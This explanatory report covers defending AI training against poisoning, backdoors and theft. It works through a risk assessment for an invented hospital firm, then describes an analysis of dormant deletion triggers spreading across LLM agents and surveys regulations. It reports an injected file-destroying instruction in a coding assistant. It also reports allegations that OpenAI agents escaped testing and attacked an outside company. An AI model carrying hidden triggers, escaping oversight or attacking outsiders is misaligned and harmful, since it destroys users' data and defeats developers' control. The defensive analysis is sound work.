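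The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which are missing when nobody knows whether a backdoor exists, so it doesn't make poisoned models easy to detect. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised using a secret key. With that exception, an attacker can't rely on cryptography to stop investigators from working out the trigger once they have collected enough examples from an attack or from testing.

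Insiders and publishers of ready-made models are in a stronger position because they can change the weights or the random numbers directly. A developer can make the random numbers harder to rig by deriving them from a value others can check, such as the dataset hash Choi's team used, and by letting outsiders replay parts of the training run. People who download a model can't check its random numbers unless the publisher provides this kind of evidence.

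## Assessing the risks of a training run

No test or record can prove that nobody has tampered with a model, and few developers can afford every defence. A risk assessment helps a developer decide which defences to pay for first and which risks to accept. It can follow seven steps: list the assets and suppliers, describe the likely attackers, trace the paths they could take, estimate how likely and how harmful an attack along each path would be, choose controls, record the remaining risk and who accepts it, and decide which events require a new assessment.

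An imaginary firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. Forty hospitals use the software, and a hospital doctor is supposed to check and sign every draft. Every probability, loss and cost given for the firm is invented.

### Assets, suppliers and questions for them

The base model is already public. The firm's most sensitive asset is the set of 20,000 patient records it uses for fine-tuning. The firm's checkpoints are sensitive too, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them. The firm also has to protect the passwords and keys to its cloud account, and the accuracy of the summaries, since a wrong dose in a letter could injure someone.

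The training run's suppliers are the base model's publisher, the hub that hosts the files, the hospitals that provided the records, a contractor whose staff wrote 5,000 example summaries, the makers of several hundred software libraries, and a cloud company. Most of these have suppliers of their own.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined an expanded edition on 5 March 2026, which NCSC New Zealand dates a day later. The guidance attaches a key question to each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A supplier can answer that with a reassuring sentence, so the firm should ask for things it can check:

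- Who produced each example, and can you remove one person's work if we ask?
- Who can change the data or model after you have approved it, and what record would a change leave?
- Which subcontractors and outside software handle our material?
- When did you last have a breach, and how soon would you tell us about the next one?
- May we see the results of your security tests, or run our own?

The answers belong in the contract. According to TechInformed, the guidance's example terms include audit rights, limits on using customer data for training, and requirements for continuity of service. A small firm can impose such terms on a contractor that wants its business, but not on a large cloud company.

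### Attackers and their paths

The firm expects attacks from criminals who want to sell patient records or hold them for ransom, and it considers an attack by a dishonest contractor or employee possible. It doesn't expect to stop a determined state, so it aims for roughly the second of RAND's five security levels. Recording these assumptions matters because anyone who later reads that a risk is "low" needs to know which attackers the estimate left out.

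The firm then traces how these attackers could reach its assets. A real assessment would cover dozens of paths, but four are enough to show the method. Each path has an opening event and three later steps. The percentage for a later step is the chance that it happens if everything before it has happened.

| Path | Attack begins during the year | Attack gets past the firm's checks | Attack works | Harm follows |
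|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Someone tampers with the contractor's examples: 2% | Reviewers accept the examples: 75% | The model learns the behaviour and tests miss it: 50% | A trigger appears and a doctor signs the bad draft: 40% |
| Malicious model file | An engineer downloads one: 5% | Scanners miss it: 60% | Its code finds passwords or records: 50% | The attacker steals records before anyone notices: 40% |
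| Compromised library | Attackers take over a library the firm uses: 30% | The firm installs the bad version: 20% | Its code finds passwords or records: 50% | The attacker steals records before anyone notices: 60% |
| Stolen checkpoint | Someone obtains a login that can read it: 4% | Nobody notices the copying: 50% | The thief recovers patient text from the weights: 50% | The thief sells or publishes it: 40% |

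### Expected loss

The probability of a whole path is the product of its steps:

p = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃)

The vertical bar means "given that". For the poisoned dataset, p is 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.003, or about once in 330 years. The firm also estimates the loss L from each path, and adds the results:

expected yearly loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ

| Path | Probability per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
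|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | 0.3% | $20 million | $60,000 |
| Malicious model file | 0.6% | $5 million | $30,000 |
| Compromised library | 1.8% | $5 million | $90,000 |
| Stolen checkpoint | 0.4% | $3 million | $12,000 |
| All four | | | $192,000 |

*All figures are invented.*

The poisoned dataset would cause the largest single loss because the faulty model would be running in 40 hospitals. The compromised library has the largest expected loss because it is six times as likely. But a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same expected loss, and this firm could survive losing $5 million but not $20 million. The firm should therefore record the largest loss next to the expected loss. It should also list possible injuries separately, since a sum of money doesn't show who would get hurt.

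### Choosing controls

The firm considers five controls and estimates how much each would change a step in the table.

| Control | Effect | Loss avoided per year | Yearly cost | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin libraries and delay updates | Chance of installing a bad version falls from 20% to 5% | $67,500 | $15,000 | 4.5 |
| Use short-lived credentials and block unapproved outgoing traffic | Halves the file, library and checkpoint paths | $66,000 | $20,000 | 3.3 |
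| Open new models on an isolated machine | Chance that hostile code finds anything useful falls from 50% to 10% | $24,000 | $8,000 | 3.0 |
| Compare models trained with and without the contractor's data | Chance that the backdoor forms and tests miss it falls from 50% to 30% | $24,000 | $30,000 | 0.8 |
| Require two people to approve copying a checkpoint | Chance of unnoticed copying falls from 50% to 10% | $9,600 | $12,000 | 0.8 |

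*All figures are invented.*

The firm has to recalculate the returns after each choice rather than work down the last column, because some controls protect against the same losses. Pinning cuts the loss through the library path to $22,500, which lowers the return on short-lived credentials from 3.3 to 1.6 and makes the isolated machine the better second purchase. Once the firm has both pinning and the isolated machine, the credentials would avoid only $20,250 in losses a year, at a cost of $20,000.

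These three controls together cost $43,000 and reduce the expected loss from $192,000 to $80,250. The poisoned dataset accounts for $60,000 of the remaining loss, since none of the controls addresses it.

### Varying the numbers

Estimates of how often attacks begin are usually the weakest. The next table varies only those estimates and considers each control by itself.

| Path | Chance that the attack begins | Expected yearly loss | Control | Loss avoided per dollar |
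|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | 0.2% to 10% | $6,000 to $300,000 | Comparing trained models | 0.08 to 4.0 |
| Malicious model file | 0.6% to 15% | $3,600 to $90,000 | Isolated machine | 0.36 to 9.0 |
| Compromised library | 10% to 60% | $30,000 to $180,000 | Pinning and delay | 1.5 to 9.0 |
| Stolen checkpoint | 1% to 8% | $3,000 to $24,000 | Two-person approval | 0.2 to 1.6 |

*All figures are invented, except that the 0.6% has some basis in a published count.*

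The 0.6 per cent comes from Ali and Case's finding of one malicious model in about 3,500 recent uploads, and is right if the firm downloads 20 models a year at random. But engineers look for well-known names, which impostors copy, so the firm's main estimate is higher.

Pinning saves more than it costs throughout these ranges. The stolen checkpoint ranks below the compromised library even when the firm compares the checkpoint's highest figure with the library's lowest.

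Other conclusions are sensitive to the estimates. If the chance that someone tampers with the contractor's data is 3 per cent instead of 2, the poisoned dataset ties with the library for the largest expected loss. Comparing trained models is worth its cost once that chance exceeds 2.5 per cent. The isolated machine is the best purchase if the rate of malicious files is at the top of its range, but it isn't worth its cost if the rate is at the bottom.

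A small firm couldn't tell 2 per cent from 3 per cent by experience, so it can't decide from the arithmetic whether to compare trained models. It might still reasonably pay for the comparison, because this is the only one of the five controls that addresses the loss that could close the company.

### When one step makes another more likely

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose two scanners each miss 20 per cent of malicious files. If their mistakes were independent, 4 per cent of the files would get past both. But an attacker who has disguised a file well enough to get it past one scanner has probably made it harder for the other to detect. If the second scanner misses 70 per cent of the files that the first missed, 14 per cent get past both. A firm that assumed independence would understate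 the risk by a factor of 3.5.

Attack paths can also be connected. An intruder who gets in through a library may find a login that can edit the training data. Expected losses can still be added, provided each probability is right and no loss is counted twice, but the connection can raise the chance of a very bad year. If the library and dataset paths were independent, both would succeed in the same year about once in 18,500 years, compared with about once in 560 years if one in ten successful library attacks also led to a successful poisoning. The expected loss could be the same in both cases, but a year with $25 million in losses would be 33 times as likely in the second.

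### The "Order 66" analysis

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 analysis by Satoshi Matsuoka, examines how separately known weaknesses in AI agents could combine into one attack. In the scenario, many agents carry a dormant rule to delete everything they can reach, and a later email or document activates it. Matsuoka borrowed the name "Order 66" from the Star Wars films, in which a short order turns an army of soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders.

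Six conditions must all hold. A malicious rule must be present, survive until it is needed, and meet something that activates it. The agent must have permission to act and be able to reach important data, and recovery must fail. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents, and there are three:

- a shared model or add-on carries the rule, and the attacker sends the trigger out widely
- the attacker plants the rule after release, for instance in a memory that several agents share, and then sends out the trigger
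- agents pass the attack on to one another

Matsuoka collected the evidence for each condition and graded it: A for a controlled experiment, B for a weakness in a real product without proven malice, C for a confirmed incident, and D for conjecture. Even if every link in an attack chain had grade C, the whole chain would remain a hypothesis until somebody observed a single attack that went through all of it. Matsuoka found no public record of such an attack up to 5 August 2026.

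The closest cases covered only part of the attack path. In July 2025, for example, an attacker inserted an instruction to destroy users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instruction failed only because of a syntax error.

The analysis treats each condition as either true or false and identifies which ones a defender has to block. It doesn't multiply probabilities, because the available success rates come from different models, tasks and settings, so their product would be meaningless. Blocking any one of the six stops the large-scale attack on every route. Otherwise, the defender has to block combinations, such as both widely sent triggers and agents infecting each other. Checking models before release isn't enough, because an attacker could plant the rule afterwards.

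Some conditions are much easier to block than others. Nobody can be sure that a model contains no hidden rule, but a program outside the model can block bulk file deletions, whatever commands the model issues. Backups that the agents can't alter allow deleted files to be restored, though they don't prevent the first deletion.

Matsuoka also gives an invented example of how parts that look safe separately can be dangerous together. In one group of agents, each infected agent infects 0.75 others of its own group on average, and in another group 0.45. Either outbreak would die out by itself. But each infected agent in the first group also infects 0.40 in the second, and each in the second infects 0.55 in the first. The combined outbreak then grows by about 9 per cent per generation. Growth occurs whenever

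b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

where a and d are the rates within the groups and b and c the rates between them. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375.

The hospital firm can use the same approach before it estimates any probabilities. Its model reaches 40 hospitals through one release, so it already meets the condition of wide reach. The model can only draft text, so a hidden rule could at worst produce a misleading letter that a doctor might catch. If the firm later lets the model change records or order drugs, the model will also meet the permission condition, even if its weights stay the same.

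### What the published guides add

Several free guides cover parts of this work. The eight-country guidance is strongest on suppliers and routine precautions. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, the 2026 edition added advice on quarantining outside data, testing models' performance and revising risk management. The guidance also warns that a performance test is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures come first.

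The Coalition for Secure AI gives more detail about training itself. Its tables describe each threat, the controls for it and its likely impact. A developer might overlook some of these threats. For example, an insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force a restart, so that training resumes from the altered copy. Someone could also falsify evaluation results to get a malicious model approved. The tables do not give likelihoods or costs.

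The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) advises organisations to start with data provenance and model signing. For the hospital firm, neither would do much to reduce the risk from the compromised library, which had the largest expected loss. No fixed order of controls can suit both a company that trains on other people's web pages and one that trains on records from three hospitals.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. An assessor tracing attack paths can go through the catalogue and check which techniques would work against a particular system. In 2025, MITRE introduced a maturity grade for each technique (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident, and "demonstrated" falls between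 the two. Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, and MITRE updates it monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). The grades don't give the probability of an attack, since "realized" shows only that a technique has been used at least once.

The Coalition for Secure AI said in 2025 that ATLAS and similar frameworks concentrated on models already in use and covered provenance and base models from untrusted sources too little. ATLAS has since grown. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from their project, but much of that growth concerned agents and language models, not training.

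OWASP, a non-profit, publishes lists of common software risks that are useful for checking an assessment for gaps. In the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, released in August, OWASP (2026) ranks supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. Both fell one place because excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. The ranking covers applications in general, so the hospital firm can't use it to determine which of its own paths matters most.

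NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, deals at length with who should be responsible for a risk and how an organisation should keep track of it. It groups the work of managing risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers particular attacks only briefly.

| Guide | Most useful for | What the firm must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-country guidance | Questioning suppliers, routine precautions | Which measures come first |
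| Coalition for Secure AI | Matching controls to threats in training | Likelihoods and costs |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tracing paths, separating research from real attacks | Which techniques fit its own systems |
| OWASP's list | Finding overlooked risks | Its own ranking |
| NIST's framework | Assigning responsibility | The technical content |

A small firm doesn't need to work through all five. The supplier questions and a search of ATLAS would cover most of what this firm needs. OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's, which saves work when a firm's customers ask about a different framework.

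### What a clean record shows

Suppose the firm has accepted 60 batches of data from contractors and never found a poisoned one. The true rate could still be well above zero. If each batch has an independent chance p of being poisoned, the chance of seeing none in n batches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. With 60 batches, the limit is 5 per cent. If the firm accepts ten batches a year, a 5 per cent rate would mean a 40 per cent chance of at least one poisoned batch each year.

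The rule also assumes that the firm would have noticed any poisoned batch. If its checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 10 per cent. The batches must be comparable as well. Sixty clean batches from a trusted contractor are weak evidence about a new contractor, or about the same one after criminals have begun to target it.

These limits make poor inputs for further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. If each limit is a 1-in-20 worst case, two at once are a 1-in-400 case, so their product is no longer the 1-in-20 worst case that the firm intended. Comparing the limits can also mislead. After 300 clean library updates and 30 clean batches of data, the limits are 1 per cent for the updates and 10 per cent for the data, but the data looks ten times as dangerous only because the firm has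 seen less of it.

An alternative is to begin with a stated belief and update it. If the firm's starting belief is worth a incidents in m imaginary batches, and it then sees k incidents in n real ones, its new estimate is

(a + k) ÷ (m + n)

A firm that starts with an estimate of one poisoned batch in 100 and then sees 60 clean ones lowers its estimate to 1/160, or about 0.6 per cent. If it starts with one in 20, it lowers its estimate to 1/80, or about 1.3 per cent. People will disagree about the starting estimate, which is a judgement, but they can see exactly what they disagree about. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* favours this approach for decisions because it is "better to be candid than conservative". The rule of three is still useful as a quick reply to anyone who says that nothing has ever gone wrong.

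### Are there enough attacks to estimate from?

The main objection is that too few attacks on AI training have been recorded for the probabilities to mean anything. The eight-country guidance says that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it gives no count that a firm could turn into a yearly rate. Multiplying four guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement, and a manager who wants a particular budget can adjust the guesses to justify it.

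The objection is right that precise figures are unjustified, and nobody should defend the 2 per cent for the poisoned dataset as a fact. But the firm still has to choose what to spend its money on, and that choice depends on beliefs about which attacks are likely, even if nobody puts numbers on them. Writing the estimates down at least lets a colleague find the one that most affects the result.

Using ranges solves part of the problem. The case for pinning libraries held across a sixfold range in the chance of an attack, so the firm can act on it without a better estimate. Where the conclusion changes within the range, as it did for comparing trained models, the firm can't decide from the estimates alone. It can then ask whether it could withstand the worst case, and pay for protection or stop the activity if it couldn't.

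Exercises can replace some guesses with measurements, but they can't show how often attackers will try. The firm could add 40 harmless marked examples to a delivery without telling its reviewers. If the reviewers accept 28, the estimated chance of poison passing review becomes 70 per cent, though with only 40 examples it could easily be off by 15 points. The result applies only to poison about as hard to spot as the test examples. MITRE is developing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, but Cunningham and Dotter describe the initial scenarios as prompt injection against chatbots, so a firm would have to design its own exercise for training data.

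That figure has to come from incident reports, which are improving. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a practitioner vote counted for the rest.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because a small danger would also produce few incidents. Vulnerability databases are also built to record software flaws, so a contractor who quietly poisoned a dataset might never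 appear in one.

Reports of failed attacks would also help. The Amazon Q instruction destroyed nothing, but it showed that an attacker could get through a large company's release process. Counts for single steps of an attack are also becoming available. Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. A firm can use such a figure for the start of an attack path even when nobody has recorded the whole path.

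### Accepting and revisiting the remaining risk

The hospital firm decides to buy four of the five controls, including the comparison of trained models. Its expected loss falls to $56,250, of which $36,000 comes from the poisoned dataset. The firm leaves out two-person approval because short-lived credentials have already halved the risk from the checkpoint path. Approval would now cost $12,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $4,800 a year.

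For each remaining risk, the firm records the path, the estimate and its range, the attackers it left out, the controls, and the name of the person who accepts the risk. The engineer who runs the training shouldn't be that person, because they can't pay for a $20 million loss and may be under pressure to deliver. An executive should accept the financial risk, and a senior clinician should have the power to refuse a risk to patients. Neither can waive the firm's legal duties. Each acceptance should expire within a year so that a successor doesn't take on the risk unknowingly.

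Some events should reopen the assessment sooner:

- the firm changes its base model, a data supplier or its cloud company
- a supplier reports a breach
- the model gains a new permission, such as writing to patient records
- ATLAS moves a relevant technique from "feasible" to "realized"
- an exercise shows that a control works much less well than the firm assumed
- the number of hospitals grows enough to change the largest possible loss

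Each event should lead to a specific change in the estimates. Suppose the contractor announces that an intruder spent a week in its systems, and the firm estimates a 20 per cent chance that the intruder altered the examples. Without the comparison of trained models, the expected loss from the poisoned dataset would now be $600,000. The comparison would avoid $240,000 of that, or $8 for every dollar it costs, up from 80 cents before the breach.

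## What laws and standards require

The hospital firm chose its defences by comparing costs, but some developers must also meet legal requirements. As of December 2026, most of these requirements apply to the few companies that train the most capable models. European and American rules go into more detail about protecting weights than about checking data, while Chinese standards do the reverse.

| Rule | Who must comply | From | Maximum penalty |
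|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
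| Chinese data standards | Providers of generative AI services to the public | November 2025 | None in the standards, but regulators can refuse to register a service |
| ETSI baseline | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | 2025 | None |

### European Union

The AI Act's "high-risk" systems include software that selects job applicants and AI built into some regulated products. For these systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has to consider both backdoors in the base model and poisoned examples in its own data. Nobody can prove that the model or the data is clean, so a regulator can judge only whether the company's measures were reasonable. The company also needs written agreements with suppliers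 of components, but the Act exempts most free open-source tools from this requirement, which would include a library like LiteLLM.

Companies originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market by the relevant deadline need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists the fine for a breach.

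Article 55 already applies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight per token, so the larger Olmo 3 model needed about

6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

or a ninth of the threshold. Providers above it must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the Commission's enforcement powers from a year later. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

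Providers can show that their security is adequate by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by another method. The code requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders (including AI models that copy themselves or sabotage training), non-state outsiders, and any others the signatory expects given what its models can do. That is close to RAND's SL3. The code doesn't list state attackers, so a signatory could try to leave them out, although that would be hard to justify for a model that foreign governments want.

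Signatories keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, receive an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and review who has access at least every six months. They also run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights. Signatories may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims. The security annex's only measure against poisoned data is "checking training data for indications of tampering".

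A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a more capable model for free, but less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm its users.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers sabotage as well as theft, but the law doesn't specify any particular protection. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework,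 it has a reason to promise little.

Under the reporting rule, developers have 15 days to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, but only if it causes death or injury. This is a large gap, because a thief could copy a leading model without the developer having to tell the state. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach, including stolen weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the law's whistleblower protections for contractors, even though contractors who work on training data may be the first to notice a problem with it.

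New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law and almost the same clause on weights, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, with the same condition about death or injury. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator, and the office can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

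### Federal requirements

The states acted "in the absence of federal legislation", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), published in March. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights and the integrity of their training, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

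The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI contractors that cover data poisoning, tampering and theft. Other developers can voluntarily use NIST's sets of security controls. One of these, SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to NIST's guide to secure software development, recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it. In 2025 NIST also began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and it plans a version for AI developers.

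### China's sampling rules

Three Chinese national standards took effect on 1 November 2025, covering pretraining and fine-tuning data, data labelling, and the security of generative AI services. They are formally recommendations, but they carry more weight in practice because services offered to the public that could influence opinion must register with the authorities, who expect a security assessment.

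TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that preceded the standard on services, sets the best-known thresholds. A developer should reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. People must then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent of them must pass. Software checks a random tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. A developer that buys data should refuse it if the seller can't vouch for its source, quality and safety.

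These rules are meant mainly to keep out prohibited content, which can be common in web data. They are poorly suited to finding a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents among ten million. A random sample of 4,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 9.5%

even if the reviewers recognise every poisoned document they see. For a 95 per cent chance they would have to read about 120,000 documents. In a corpus of one billion, the chance of finding any with 4,000 falls to 0.1 per cent.

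Finding one poisoned document in the sample wouldn't make the corpus fail, since 99.975 per cent of the sample would still pass. The software check would cover a million documents, about 25 of them poisoned, but a search for forbidden words is unlikely to flag poison written in ordinary prose.

The pass rate is too lenient for fine-tuning data as well. In the experiments by Boisvert's team, poisoning 100 of 4,000 recordings was enough to backdoor a customer service agent. If reviewers read all 4,000 and caught every bad one, the dataset would still pass with 97.5 per cent. A careful developer would remove the 100 and question the supplier, but the pass rate alone wouldn't require either step.

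### The ETSI baseline

In 2024 DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, consulted on a voluntary code for AI security that could become the basis of a global standard. It published the code in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026.

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* sets out 13 baseline principles that cover AI systems from design to retirement. Developers are expected to publish hashes of the model components they share and to record where they obtained public training data, because poisoned data is usually discovered only after training, if at all. A developer that uses an outside provider "shall" carry out due diligence (a requirement) and "should" make sure the provider follows the code too (a recommendation).

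### Training, suppliers and inspection

| Rule | Covers training before release? | Reaches suppliers? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Indirectly, through the system that goes on sale | Through the provider's contracts | Mostly the provider; national authorities can investigate |
| Article 55 and the code | Yes | Mainly contractors with access to weights | The AI Office, which receives full reports |
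| SB 53 | Yes, for weights | No | The Attorney General can sue, but there are no routine inspections |
| RAISE Act | Yes, for weights | No | A new state office will receive reports; the Attorney General can sue |
| Chinese standards | Yes, for data | Through conditions on buying data | Regulators review an assessment before launch |
| ETSI baseline | Yes | Through due diligence | Nobody, unless a customer asks for an audit |

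Suppliers are the weakest point. Neither state's AI law would have imposed any duties on Mercor before its breach, because both laws regulate the company that trains the model and let it decide what to require of everyone else.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer yet under SB 53 or Article 55. The most important case, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older law. The state's Attorney General opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November, and the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

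The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, general law will apply to what a developer does before release, and a court could order changes as well as impose a fine.

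Private groups cannot sue over a developer's framework under SB 53 or RAISE, so they too have turned to unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Both lawsuits concern agents that attacked outsiders and may not settle how well a developer must protect its data and weights from attack.

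### How specific the rules should be

Specific rules give an inspector something to check and stop companies from competing by cutting security budgets. California's approach loses much of this advantage because a company that promises only "appropriate" access controls will rarely break its promise. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is also about 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

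The argument against specific rules is that attacks change faster than laws, and that companies may work to meet a number in a rule even when it measures the wrong thing. China's 4,000 items show how a number can become such a target. Lawmakers also have to act on limited evidence. An earlier California State Assembly analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared.

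The European code is a reasonable compromise because it sets the aim, lists a default measure and requires any company that departs from that measure to explain why. It works best for protecting model weights, where the defences are well understood. For poisoned data, requiring records of where the data came from and tests of the trained model could be more useful than setting a pass rate for samples.

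### How much to keep secret

A published list of defences can help an attacker choose a way in. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact details whose publication would harm their security, provided they explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Signatories of the European code likewise publish only summaries.

Secrecy also hides weak security. Customers can't compare developers' security unless the developers disclose which attackers they can stop, and a company can use a disclosure exception to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

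Europe handles this better than California because the AI Office receives the full framework and model report even when the public doesn't. But an office that holds every leading developer's security plans is a valuable target, as Mercor was. Regulators could reduce that risk by inspecting the most sensitive details on the developer's premises and keeping only their conclusions. Developers could also publish the level of attacker they aim to stop, and whether an outside tester agreed that they could, without revealing where the weights are.
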